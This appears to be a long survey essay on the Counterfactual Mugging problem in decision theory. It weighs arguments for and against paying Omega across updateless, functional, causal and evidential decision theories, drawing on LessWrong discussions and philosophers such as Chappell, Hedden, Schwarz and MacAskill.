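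An agent can learn the result of a toss that hasn't happened yet. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* describes an Omega that will toss its coin a thousand years from now, has already foreseen tails, and asks for the $100 today. Once Omega tells the agent this, the agent can no longer profit by committing to pay, even though the toss is still a thousand years away.

An agent that doesn't know when Omega makes its predictions should usually bind itself anyway. If the coin is fair and the agent hasn't learned the result, the gain is 5,000*k* − 50, where *k* is the agent's probability that the prediction is still to come. The gain is positive if *k* is more than 1%. For an EDT agent, the date of the prediction doesn't matter, as long as the agent binds itself before it learns the result. If it binds itself on Wednesday, that is evidence that Omega predicted the binding on Tuesday, so the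 second row is worth $4,950 to it.

The agent in the table must also have heard the rules in a way that did not reveal the result. If Omega explains the game only on tails, as happens with Nesov's player, an agent who hears the explanation learns that the coin landed tails.

### Changing oneself in advance

Someone who has never heard of Omega can't sign a contract about it, but she could commit to following, from now on, whatever policy is best by the beliefs she has today. A computer program could do this by rewriting its own code, which decision theorists call *self-modification*. A CDT agent that expects to meet predictors would modify itself in this way, since it loses nothing by doing so and raises its expected winnings from every prediction still to come.

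People can't rewrite themselves so thoroughly, but a partial change also helps. If an agent would pay with probability *r*, and Omega predicts payment with that same probability, the agent can expect to gain $4,950 × *r*. Strengthening the agent's resolve enough to raise *r* from 10% to 30% adds $990.

Suppose Omega tosses a coin on Sunday and a player modifies herself on Monday. On Tuesday, Omega predicts what she would do, and on Wednesday it tells her that the coin landed tails. She pays, because on Monday she didn't know how the coin had landed and Omega hadn't yet made its prediction. If she follows CDT about predictions made before she modified herself, she refuses when Omega tells her on Wednesday that it made its prediction before Monday. She also refuses if she already knew on Monday that the coin had landed tails.

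Suppose Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads. The sky is blue, so the coin landed tails, and Omega asks for $100. This is the clearest case of a result that the agent has always known, because everyone has grown up under a blue sky. Becoming a person who pays in this case would not have been profitable at any point in anyone's life, so self-modification gives no reason to pay.

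A defender of paying can reply that, if the coin landed heads, Omega has to work out what someone under a blue sky would do. That person would notice that the sky had always been blue, conclude that there was nothing to gain, and refuse. Omega would foresee this and give the people under the green sky nothing. Their loss arises exactly as it does in Nesov's case, where the player argues from an announcement instead of the colour of the sky. The reply is correct about the loss, but the loss appears only in a calculation that starts with heads and tails equally likely, and nobody in this case has ever had those beliefs. The reply will persuade only someone who already thinks that beliefs no one held can settle what to do.

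Adding an entry fee shows the same limit. If a player must pay $1 before the toss to take part, and then $100 on tails, someone who pays both sums can expect $4,949. Someone who pays the dollar and then refuses on tails loses a dollar every time, since Omega foresees the refusal. This sure loss doesn't prove that refusing is irrational, because a sophisticated chooser would foresee her own refusal and keep the dollar. Only a myopic chooser would pay the fee and then refuse. And in the green-sky case, no one could ever have paid the fee.

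### Which earlier beliefs?

Nesov's player didn't modify herself, and she had no opinion about Omega before it spoke to her. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from 2009, asks people who would pay Omega how an updateless agent in her position gets the probability of one half. It answers that Omega said the coin was fair, and that each side had a probability of one half until Omega announced the result.

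But Omega told her the rules and the result together, so she never knew the rules without knowing the result. She has to construct that state by removing one fact from what she now knows. One reader in the *Counterfactual Mugging* thread asked why she should do so. Judging by what he knows when Omega asks, he would want never to have committed himself, but judging by what he would know if he heard the rules first, he would want to have committed himself. He thought it natural to use the information he actually had, and added that doing so also wins, "at least in this world".

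The reader who had run into trouble with "perfect knowledge" tried a narrower rule, under which he would pay if learning some true fact would have led his past self to commit to paying. This doesn't settle the matter either. Learning that Omega was going to offer this game would have led him to commit, but also learning that the coin was going to land tails would have led him not to. The rule needs some reason for letting the past self know about the game but not the coin.

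A past self isn't guaranteed to be ignorant of the result just because the coin hasn't landed, as the deterministic coin in Nesov's postscript shows. If the state of the world a century ago already fixed the result, then someone who knew that state exactly and could calculate what followed would have known then that the coin would land tails. The coin only needs to have even odds *for you* at the start, so the expected gain from paying is still $4,950 even if almost no worlds contain heads.

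Someone could instead hold that the right starting probabilities are the physical chances. For a deterministic coin that lands tails, this puts the probability of heads at or near zero, and the agent refuses to pay if that probability is below 1/101. I. J. Good's theorem and the standard rules for updating don't settle which starting point is correct, since both begin with whatever probabilities the agent already has.

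### The opposite predictor

The choice of starting beliefs matters even more if other predictors are possible, such as No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly the people who would refuse Omega. With Nesov's payoffs, paying Omega is the better policy only if the probability *p* of meeting No-mega instead is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. The reader who first worked this out in the *Counterfactual Mugging* thread got 9/29, or about 0.31, because he set the payment at a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.

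Meeting Omega leaves the player almost no chance of dealing with No-mega, which is a natural reason to ignore No-mega. Learning how the coin landed likewise leaves no chance of heads. Another reader in the thread put this as a dilemma. If the agent never updates, it should choose its policy by the beliefs it held before it knew which predictor it would meet. If it does update, it should take account of both meeting Omega and the coin, and paying then loses $100. To pay because of heads while ignoring No-mega, the agent has to update on meeting Omega but not on the coin.

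| What the agent sets aside | Paying is worth | Refusing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$100 | $0 |
| The result of the toss | $4,950 | $0 |
| The result, and which predictor it met (*p* = 0.1) | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| The result, and which predictor it met (*p* = 0.5) | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Some have concluded from this that even an updateless agent should refuse to pay Omega. The agent starts with no reason to think Omega likelier than No-mega, so it should give them equal weight, and at equal weights refusing is better. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a discussion of Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), replies that thought experiments normally specify the agent's starting beliefs, as Nesov's does by stipulating Omega. Outside thought experiments, an agent would presumably have a very broad set of starting beliefs, and it would pay only because it thought predictors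 like Omega were more common than predictors like No-mega.

There is some reason to think that No-mega is less likely than Omega. A common way of setting very broad starting beliefs halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. No-mega's payments depend on how people would behave in Omega's game, so a description of No-mega has to include that game and add something more. Paying is better as long as No-mega has less than 49.5% of Omega's weight, so two extra bits would be enough, but one would leave No-mega slightly too likely, at 50%.

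That argument works against No-mega as the reader defined it, but a simpler rival might not need to mention Omega. Something that rewarded people for refusing to hand over money to strangers with odd stories would have much the same effect and isn't obviously harder to describe than Omega. The reader who invented No-mega said he didn't expect to meet either predictor but couldn't rule out fallible human versions of both, so he wasn't committing himself either way.

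One can keep inventing predictors indefinitely. If No-mega is allowed, so is a predictor that gives $50,000 to everyone who would pay Omega, and it would make paying the better policy again if it were a fifth as likely as No-mega. An agent with no information about any of these predictors might reasonably treat them as cancelling out and decide based on the stipulated game alone. No-mega also isn't a special problem for paying, since with enough invented predictors one could make an updateless agent do anything in any thought experiment.

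### Revising the starting beliefs

The survey *Embedded Agency* points out that deferring to an earlier self works only if that self could foresee the situation. Someone who has never imagined a predictor like Omega has not assigned a probability to meeting one and has no plan for what to do.

One solution is to start with beliefs broad enough to include every possibility. *In defense of open minded UDT* raises the problem that such beliefs include many strange possibilities, such as imaginary gods who issue arbitrary commands. An updating agent that sees no sign of a particular god can ignore its commands. An updateless agent still counts the worlds in which the god exists, so it may obey a command in this world for the sake of a reward in one of those. No-mega is one such god, and it commands agents to refuse Omega.

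Someone replied there that updating agents can have the same trouble. An agent might begin with a high probability that a god who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples. It would then never eat an apple, and no evidence could change its mind. The commenter asked whether reasonable starting beliefs wouldn't solve the problem for both kinds of agent. They would help, but the updateless agent needs more of its starting beliefs to be reasonable. The updating agent needs sensible probabilities only for gods that no evidence could count against, because it can correct the others from experience. The updateless agent needs them for every god it might have met, including those it now knows don't exist.

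Another solution is to begin with narrower beliefs and revise them as new possibilities come to mind. When Nesov's player heard about the game, she would estimate how likely she would have thought it if it had occurred to her earlier, and add it to her starting beliefs with heads and tails equally likely. She would then choose the best policy under the revised beliefs, which is to pay. If somebody later told her about No-mega, she would add that too, and would still pay unless she gave it more than about a third of the weight.

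The revision is supposed to take in new possibilities without new evidence, but a player can learn both from a single sentence. When she hears "I tossed a fair coin, and it came up tails," she learns that such a game exists and how it turned out. She has to add the game to her starting beliefs and keep the result out of them. This division is at least clear for an empirical coin, because a person could know all about the game without knowing how the coin would land, so the state she is trying to reconstruct is one that a person could be in.

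### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the 10,000th digit of pi is odd and pays on the same terms as before if it is even. This logical coin was never tossed at any particular time, since the digit could not have been different. It is also unclear when the agent learns the result, because it could calculate the digit from what it already knows. It might learn the result when Omega announces it, when it finishes the calculation, or, on a strict view, as soon as it understands what pi is.

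The strict view comes from the ordinary rules of probability, which require a probability of 1 for anything that follows logically from what one already accepts. A perfectly consistent set of beliefs that includes the definition of pi therefore includes the digit, so no matter how far back the agent goes, no such set makes odd and even equally likely. An agent can be perfectly consistent and still not know how an empirical coin landed, but its uncertainty about a logical coin is due to not having done the calculation.

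An agent that hasn't calculated the digit still has a reason to commit itself. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers someone who must choose a decision procedure now, when she can't compute the digit, knowing that she will be able to compute it after Omega makes its offer. If she gives odd and even equal chances today, she will probably want a procedure that still pays when it faces a proof that the digit is odd. She is in the first row of the earlier table, because she doesn't know the result and Omega hasn't made its prediction.

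When the player had no chance to commit before the toss, as in Nesov's case, an updateless agent must decide how much of the mathematics it knows to ignore. If Omega used the first decimal digit of pi, which is 1, hardly anyone would think the player should reason as if it might have been even. Doing so seems more reasonable for the 10,000th digit, and more reasonable still for a digit that nobody could compute in a lifetime, but these digits differ only in how long they take to calculate. A person with a pencil would find it natural to treat the 10,000th digit as unknown, while a fast computer would have no reason to. The same request could therefore call for different answers from two players who differ only in how fast they calculate.

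The player can recover a clear state of ignorance if Omega picked the digit by a method that favoured neither odd nor even, and she didn't know which digit it would pick. About half of the digits it might have chosen are even, so she can return to her beliefs before she knew its choice and give each side a probability of one half, without pretending to be ignorant of any mathematics. But Omega's choice of digit is then just another empirical coin. If the rules had always named the 10,000th digit, she could be uncertain only about her own arithmetic.

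## Why might an agent that never committed still be right to pay?

Nesov's player hears about the game too late to commit to paying, so if she should pay, it can't be because she promised to. Some defenders of paying argue that a good way of making decisions is one you would never want to replace. Others point to similar cases in which refusers actually end up worse off. But in Nesov's game, refusing leaves the player worse off only if the coin lands heads, and she knows it landed tails.

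### Wanting to be a payer

A commenter in the *Counterfactual Mugging* thread imagines that the coin lands heads and Omega apologises to you. It says it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay $100 on tails. You would then wish you had been a payer. Before the toss, this encounter is as likely as the one in which Omega asks for money, so you should want to be a payer. The commenter concludes that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation, you had better do it when the situation arises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *Functional Decision Theory*, replied that this was much of the motivation for his own choice of decision theory.

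The wish doesn't prove much by itself. Another reader reversed the sums, so that Omega says it would have given you $100 if you had been willing to pay it $10,000 on tails. You would again wish you had been willing, although with a fair coin that policy loses $4,950 on average. The first commenter answered that it depends on the odds. If Omega asked for the $10,000 only once in a billion games, and otherwise gave $100 to anyone who would have paid, being a payer would cost an average of a thousandth of a cent per game and bring in nearly the full $100. The apology makes the ex ante calculation vivid, but the argument still depends on that calculation.

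Yudkowsky's own argument in the thread appeals to *reflective consistency*. A way of making decisions is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it, and thinks about how it will choose in future, has no wish to switch to another. Yudkowsky worked on artificial agents that could rewrite themselves, and he wanted a way of choosing that such an agent would keep. Any agent that doesn't pay in situations like this, he said, will change itself into one that does. A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, an essay by Abram Demski, adds that it is a waste of time to study theories that an agent would soon discard. The argument goes like this:

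```
1. If an updating agent could choose in advance how to behave in
   Omega's game, it would choose to pay.
2. So by its own lights, it should replace its way of choosing.
3. A way of choosing that calls for its own replacement is not
   the right one.
4. The replacement pays when Omega asks.
5. So paying is right, even for an agent that never made the change.
```

The fourth step is the weak one. Suppose the updating agent first thinks about its future behaviour just after Omega announces tails. It would gain by becoming an agent that pays in every later game, but it would gain nothing by paying in this one. If it adopts the policy "pay from now on, except this time", it has no reason to change again, so it is reflectively consistent from then on and keeps the $100.

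Yudkowsky rejected such exceptions, holding that "What would you precommit to?" and "What will you do?" should be the same question. A reader replied that the two questions concern different situations here, because Nesov's player never knew about the game without also knowing how the coin had landed.

Consistency between plans and actions also isn't a reason to pay rather than refuse. Another commenter in the thread says that if you wouldn't hand over the $100 when asked, you shouldn't plan to. An agent can meet that requirement by planning to refuse and then refusing. Before the toss, this plan is worth $4,950 less than planning to pay, but that is an objection only for someone who already thinks ex ante value should settle what to do on tails.

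### A good disposition and a bad act

Richard Chappell, a philosopher, denies that you should always act on a disposition you would want to have. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010), he adapts a story from Derek Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, so Joe shines them. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, whatever the consequences. Tom can see this, so he leaves Joe alone. One day, because of a mental glitch, Tom threatens him anyway. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both. Chappell thinks Joe was right to take the pill but disastrously foolish to ignore the last threat.

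Chappell had drawn the underlying distinction a year earlier, in *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009). A disposition is desirable if it has high expected value all things considered, including how other people respond to it. It is rationality-enhancing if it has high expected value through the acts it leads you to perform. The value of being a payer divides neatly between the two:

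```
Through Omega's response to the disposition:  0.5 × 10,000 = +$5,000
Through the act of paying on tails:           0.5 × (−100) =    −$50
All things considered:                                       +$4,950
```

On this view, being a payer is desirable but not rationality-enhancing. Someone who accepts Chappell's distinction can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about which disposition to want and still deny that paying is rational.

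Some of Chappell's other examples are easier to answer. He imagines a demon that tortures anyone who reasons too well, to show that irrationality can be beneficial. A commenter objects that the demon punishes people for how they think, whereas decision theories like Yudkowsky's are for cases where only what you would do matters. Omega's game is such a case, since it rewards anyone who would pay on tails, whatever their reason.

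Joe's story isn't open to this objection, because Tom cares only about what Joe would do. But a defender of paying can say that Joe took the wrong pill. Tom's glitch didn't depend on how Joe would respond, so a better pill would have made Joe ignore Tom's ordinary threats and give in to those caused by a glitch, provided that he could tell them apart. Omega's player can't improve her disposition in the same way, because Omega rewards her on heads only if she would pay on tails. If Joe can't tell the threats apart, his position is much closer to hers, and people who think he should save his life have some reason to think she should keep her money.

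Yudkowsky also holds that a rational person should never envy someone else merely for her choice. In Newcomb's problem this counts against taking both boxes, because people who do so envy those who took only the closed box. Chappell replies that the two-boxers envy the others' disposition, and would like to have it and still take both boxes. In Omega's game the principle doesn't help either side, because on heads refusers envy the payers their $10,000, and on tails payers envy the refusers, who are $100 better off.

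### When Omega asks on both sides

Ten years after Nesov's post, Chris Leong and another LessWrong user, Cousin_it, independently devised a version in which refusers lose money however the coin lands. A late comment in the *Counterfactual Mugging* thread describes it as the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks for $100, whichever side came up. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had it told you the opposite result. With a perfect Omega, the four possible policies have these results, in dollars:

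| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | +9,900 | +9,900 | +9,900 |
| Pay on tails only | −100 | +10,000 | +4,950 |
| Pay on heads only | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 |
| Refuse on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If you always pay, you give up $100 and receive $10,000, so you finish with $9,900 whichever way the coin falls. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma between you on tails and you on heads. Refusing on one side saves you $100 whatever you would do on the other, but if you refuse on both sides, you get nothing instead of $9,900.

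In Nesov's game, a refuser can say that the $10,000 was only available in a world that doesn't exist. In the symmetric version she can't say that, because she is $9,900 poorer than a payer in the actual world. She is poorer because she took what she would have done if the coin had fallen the other way as fixed, and then asked which act was better given how it did fall. This therefore counts against the principle that, once you know how the coin fell, you can ignore what you would have done if it had fallen the other way.

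However, an updating agent might pay in the symmetric game and still refuse in Nesov's. Suppose an EDT agent has learned that the coin landed tails. If it pays, it thinks there is a probability *m* that it would also have paid on heads, and if it refuses, it thinks that probability is *n*. Paying is better when:

```
10,000m − 100 > 10,000n
m − n > 0.01
```

A person is likely to make the same choice on heads and tails, since she reasons in much the same way on both. If she pays on tails, that is good evidence that she would have paid on heads, and so that Omega is about to give her $10,000. This gives her a reason to pay even if she doesn't care what happens on heads. In Nesov's game, Omega never pays out on tails, so the same agent refuses without contradicting herself.

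Making the two sides less alike could loosen this connection. For example, Omega could ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, and someone who would pay $100 might balk at $200. But an EDT agent would still do better to pay on tails if *m* exceeded *n* by more than two percentage points, so even a weak connection would be enough. If Omega has already made its prediction, a CDT agent refuses however strong the connection is, because paying can't affect the prediction.

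The symmetric game is harder if the agent can choose differently on heads and tails. If it compares all four policies by what it believes after the coin lands tails, the best is "pay on heads only", worth $10,000, so it refuses to pay. After heads, the best is "pay on tails only", so it refuses then too. It gets $0 either way, even though it compares whole policies. To get the $9,900, it also has to judge the policies by its beliefs before the toss, when paying on both sides has the highest average payoff.

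If the agent always makes the same choice on heads as on tails, only the first and last rows of the table remain. Paying is then better on either side, whatever the agent believes about the coin. This agent does well without evaluating its choices ex ante, so its success in the symmetric game gives it no reason to pay Nesov's Omega.

### Alice's low card

In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, hiding a low card is the equivalent of paying Omega, and it is a familiar policy, because it is how people keep secrets. If Bob gives a probability *p* that Alice's card is high, he loses *p*² dollars if it is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high. Suppose he believes it is high with probability *b*. His expected loss is then:

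```
b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p²
```

This is smallest when *p* equals *b*, which is why Bob answers honestly. Now suppose Alice never shows a high card and shows a low card with probability *s*, and Bob knows this about her. If she shows nothing, his probability that the card is high is:

```
0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − s)) = 1/(2 − s)
```

She shows nothing with probability (2 − *s*)/2, and loses 1/(2 − *s*)² dollars when she does. Her average loss is therefore 1/(2(2 − *s*)) dollars:

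| How often Alice shows a low card | Loss on a low card, on average | Loss on a high card | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Half the time | 22 cents | 44 cents | 33 cents |
| Always | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |

The more often Alice shows her low cards, the more she loses overall. Hiding them is better whatever the mix of cards in the deck. If the card is high with probability *h*, she loses *h*² dollars on average by always hiding and *h* dollars by always showing low cards. If one card in ten is high, she loses 1 cent by hiding and 10 cents by showing. If nine in ten are high, she loses 81 cents by hiding and 90 cents by showing.

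*Embedded Agency* stipulates that Alice plays only once and that Bob is in the next room, where he can't read her face. If it is still sensible for her to hide a low card, the argument goes, then it is sensible to pay Omega, because both mean accepting a small loss now for the sake of what would have happened if the card or coin had come out differently.

An updating Alice can reply that showing a low card costs her nothing and hiding it costs her *p*² dollars, so she can't do better than to show it, whatever Bob believes. Before the draw she would want to commit visibly to hiding her card, high or low, but once she holds a low card, she has no high card to hide.

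Secrecy may also appeal to us because everyday situations recur. A doctor who won't say whether a man is her patient, even when he isn't, protects her actual patients, because others will ask about them later. Alice will never play again, so her silence can't protect her in a later game. Someone who would refuse to pay Omega can therefore consistently show the low card.

### The hitchhiker in the city

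People who think it absurd to pay Omega may still think that Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver once she reaches the city. By then she is already out of the desert, just as the coin has already landed, and paying can't bring her anything more. The updating agent refused Omega because paying would do it no further good. If the hitchhiker should pay, that reason isn't always enough to justify keeping your money.

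But the hitchhiker told the driver she would pay, and she owes him her life, whereas Nesov's player has promised nothing and received nothing. One person in the *Counterfactual Mugging* thread asks why anyone should keep an agreement she never made.

Another reader tried to find a case where you feel you owe money without having promised it. A company sells a hundred lottery tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. While you are out, the company comes to your house with the last two tickets, both unscratched, after all the others have lost. Your neighbour buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and he would like his $100 back. One reply was that you owe it to him. Others pointed out that you have to go on living next to him and might want him to do the same again. Unlike Omega, he also didn't make his offer depend on whether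 you would repay him for a losing ticket. The example gives a good reason to repay a helpful neighbour, but it doesn't show that you should pay Omega.

The hitchhiker also benefits in her own world. She is alive in the city because the driver could see that she would pay. One commenter compares Omega's game to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day that will make you briefly ill. You get the money before it is time to drink. Drinking the toxin is therefore much more like paying the hitchhiker's $1,000 than paying Omega's $100, because the person who has to drink is the one who got the money.

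### Two kinds of gain

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* draws the distinction between all-upside cases like the hitchhiker's and mixed-upside cases like Omega's game. Demski adds that in a mixed-upside case, whether the policy has a higher expected value depends entirely on the starting probabilities. A decision theory can capture the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones, so someone can pay the driver and refuse Omega on principle.

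A commenter on the essay objects that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases, and suggests that the cases differ in whether the person choosing would still exist if she chose otherwise. If the driver never makes mistakes, a passenger who wouldn't pay never reaches the city, so no version of her is there to keep the $1,000. Nesov's player still exists on tails if she refuses, and she keeps her $100. Demski agreed that ruling out possibilities is certain to be an improvement with all-upside policies but is a gamble with mixed-upside ones.

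By that standard, Parfit's hitchhiker is only an all-upside case if the driver is perfect. Suppose, as before, that she counts death as a loss of $1,000,000, and that he is wrong about 1% of people, whatever they are like:

| The hitchhiker's policy | Driver is right (99%) | Driver is wrong (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the city | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | −10,990 |
| Keep the money | −1,000,000 | 0 | −990,000 |

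The policy of paying the driver is better by $979,010 on average, but worse in the 1% of cases where the driver makes a mistake. In those cases, a woman who would have paid dies in the desert, and one who would not have paid gets a free ride. Paying the driver is therefore also a gamble, though a far safer one than paying Omega.

One can also turn the symmetric game into a mixed-upside case by changing one number. Suppose Omega still pays $10,000 on heads but reduces the reward on tails, and the agent's choices on the two sides always match. Paying on both sides then has these results, in dollars, compared with nothing for refusing on both:

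| Reward on tails | Payer's result on tails | Payer's result on heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +9,900 | +9,900 | +9,900 |
| 101 | +1 | +9,900 | +4,950.50 |
| 99 | −1 | +9,900 | +4,949.50 |
| 0 | −100 | +9,900 | +4,900 |

When the reward drops from $101 to $99, the average falls by $1, but an updating agent on tails switches from paying to refusing. Someone who judges the choice only by its ex ante value will find it strange that so small a change reverses the decision, while a refuser will find it natural, because paying on tails would now lose her a dollar. The example doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the two sides differ over whether the $9,900 on heads still counts.

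*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, also by Demski, makes the mixed-upside case harder to accept. Suppose you pay Omega, and a week later it asks for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. By the beliefs you held before the toss, the second request is as good a deal as the first. If Omega asked every week for a year, you would lose $5,200 on tails. On heads you would have received $520,000, so your policy of paying would be worth $257,400 on average before the toss.

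If the coin were tossed again each week, a payer would probably recover all her losses within a few weeks. Here she never would, because every payment depends on the same toss, which she knows landed tails. Even if she chose her policy as though she didn't know the outcome, risk aversion would eventually make her stop paying. If her utility were the logarithm of her wealth and she started with $10,000, her best policy would be to pay for about fifty weeks, giving Omega half of her money in total.

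## Why do some hold that refusing is correct?

A refuser can agree that payers do $4,950 better on average and that she would have committed to paying if she had had the chance. She denies only that either fact gives her a reason to hand over $100 once she knows the coin landed tails. Philosophers had been defending such choices for three decades before Nesov's post, mostly in discussions of Newcomb's problem.

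### When a predictor rewards irrationality

In Newcomb's problem, people who take both boxes usually leave with $1,000, and people who take only the closed box usually leave with $1,000,000. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, accepted this and still thought it rational to take both. They concluded that if a good predictor rewards the irrational choice, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), similarly says that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally.

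Both papers are about Newcomb's problem, but their argument also applies to Omega, who reserves the $10,000 for people who would pay on tails. If paying on tails is irrational, then Omega rewards irrationality, and the refuser's lower expected payoff doesn't show that she has made a mistake. The argument is easier to make here than in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers leave with far more money than two-boxers, because among people Omega has asked for $100, refusers leave with $100 more than payers.

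Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) is a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). An agent that follows FDT considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer or another, including the effect on any prediction that depends on that procedure. In one of Schwarz's examples, a blackmailer knows something that would ruin you if it became public, and he will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a position again. Under FDT you should refuse, because blackmailers rarely approach people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the blackmailer has already approached you and refusing can't change that.

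Nesov's player can't choose heads either, and in one respect her case for refusing is stronger than the blackmail victim's case for paying in Schwarz's example. A defender of FDT can say that people who would refuse the blackmailer are almost never blackmailed, but nothing the player would do makes tails less likely.

Schwarz also doubts that people need a new theory of rational choice to get the benefits of such dispositions. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission has reason to refuse the blackmailer even under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. A CDT agent that valued the act of paying Omega at more than $100 would pay on tails, and Omega would reward it on heads. An agent could therefore get the same results by having different desires, which weakens the argument that paying is rational because payers do well. But this doesn't tell Nesov's player what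 to do if she wants only money.

Lewis didn't expect the moral about rewarded irrationality to convince his opponents. He imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people whose choice is irrational by the standard of EDT. Such a predictor is impossible, because promising to reward a choice makes it the better news, and so rational by that standard. One-boxers can therefore consistently reject the moral, and Lewis called the dispute "a standoff".

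The same contradiction arises if Omega tries to reward people who are irrational by the standard of updateless choice. Suppose it announces that on heads it will give $10,000 to anyone who would follow, on tails, whichever policy has the lower ex ante value:

```
If paying is the worse policy, payers collect on heads:
      paying is worth $4,950 and refusing $0.
If refusing is the worse policy, refusers collect on heads:
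      refusing is worth $5,000 and paying -$50.
If the policies are equally good, nobody collects:
      paying is worth -$50 and refusing $0.
```

Each result contradicts the assumption it started from. Omega can, without such a contradiction, reward a choice that is irrational by an updating agent's standard, because paying on tails still loses $100 whatever the reward on heads. So only someone who already evaluates the choice given that the coin landed tails can complain that Omega rewards irrationality. The refuser can consistently explain her lower expected payoff this way, but the explanation gives a payer no reason to change his mind. Schwarz likewise concedes that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict on the blackmailer from neutral premises.

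### Judging a person at a time

Hedden (2012) gives a more general argument for refusing in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. Hedden holds that the requirements of rationality apply to a *time-slice* of a person, meaning the person at one moment, because what you ought to do should depend only on your present state of mind. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a *synchronic* requirement as one about how things ought to be at one time, and a *diachronic* requirement as one about how they ought to be across time. According to *time-slice rationality*, all the fundamental requirements are synchronic.

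Hedden applies this to what your options are. It would be excellent if someone had discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, but it makes no sense to say that you ought to bring this about now. He holds that an option must be something you can do and believe you can do, and that your beliefs and desires must determine which options you have. He concludes that your options are the decisions you can make now. When Omega asks for money, the player can decide to pay or decide to refuse. Choosing a policy for both sides of the coin is no longer one of her options, and given what she believes, deciding to pay loses her $100.

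Hedden argues that someone isn't irrational just because a series of choices leaves her worse off for certain. If a player paid a $1 entry fee for Omega's game and then refused to pay on tails, Hedden would judge the two decisions separately and would not call her irrational because of her sure loss.

A reviewer of Hedden's later book, *Reasons without Persons*, questions whether the view is too lenient. The reviewer discusses a student, Capricious Carrie, who wants a degree but changes her mind every day about what to study. Each day, her chosen subject fits her wish to graduate, so Hedden seems unable to call her irrational, although at this rate she will never graduate. The reviewer isn't sure that this counts against him, since Carrie may be indecisive rather than irrational. Nesov's player is easier to defend than Carrie because the player heard the rules and the result together and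 so has no plan to abandon. Someone who thinks that people should stick to their plans can still think she may keep her money.

But a defender of paying can agree that a person's rationality should be assessed at a single time. Meacham's cohesive decision theory evaluates the player's present choice using initial probabilities, which she need not have held at any earlier time, and it can recommend paying. The argument for refusing therefore also needs the premise that her choice should follow her present beliefs about the coin.

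Hedden says that if you have good reason to believe some pills are painkillers, there is a sense in which you ought to give them to a friend with a headache, even if they are really rat poison. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't favour updating over choosing a policy, since the two methods agree here, as they do in most decisions.

### Whose winnings count

Defenders of paying often say that a theory of rational choice should be one whose followers get good results. In Nesov's game, the answer depends on which players one counts:

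| Players counted | Average result for payers | Average result for refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, whichever way the coin lands | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Only those who have a choice to make | −$100 | $0 |

In a comment under his review, Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Refusing does better by that test, because the only decision in Nesov's game comes after Omega has asked for the money. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and that he can't prove his own test is the right one.

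*Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue about Newcomb's problem, takes up the same dispute. Erica tells Chloe, a two-boxer, that ending up with only $10,000 is evidence that she chose irrationally. Chloe points to Chris, another two-boxer, who got lucky and finished with $1,010,000, more than Erica has. Erica replies that they should compare average winnings over many plays, not individual players.

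In Omega's game, Erica's reply raises the question of what the players should repeat. Payers do better if they repeat the whole game with a new toss each time, but worse if they repeat only the part where Omega has announced tails. The refuser also doesn't need Chris's luck, because she is certain to do better than a payer in the same position.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher MacAskill attributes part of the dispute to unclear talk about what a decision theory assesses. It could assess acts, characters or methods of making decisions, and the best method may not always pick the best act. In chess, checkmate defines winning, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early in the game. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, so he thinks the success of FDT agents would at most show that FDT is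 a good method. He doubts even that, because the best method depends on the world. For example, he would not want his child to follow FDT in a world where its followers were burned at the stake.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a defence of FDT against a recent attack by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, objects that critics never scrutinise other ways of making decisions this closely. That seems a fair answer to the example of the stake, since one could imagine a world that persecutes the followers of any theory. Schwarz has a harder example that involves no persecution. You know that having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not exist, and your father probably followed FDT when he faced the same choice. If FDT recommended childlessness, you would probably never have been born, so under FDT you should have the child. A CDT agent stays childless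 and has a much better life. Like an agent who pays on tails, the FDT agent accepts a loss for the sake of something already settled.

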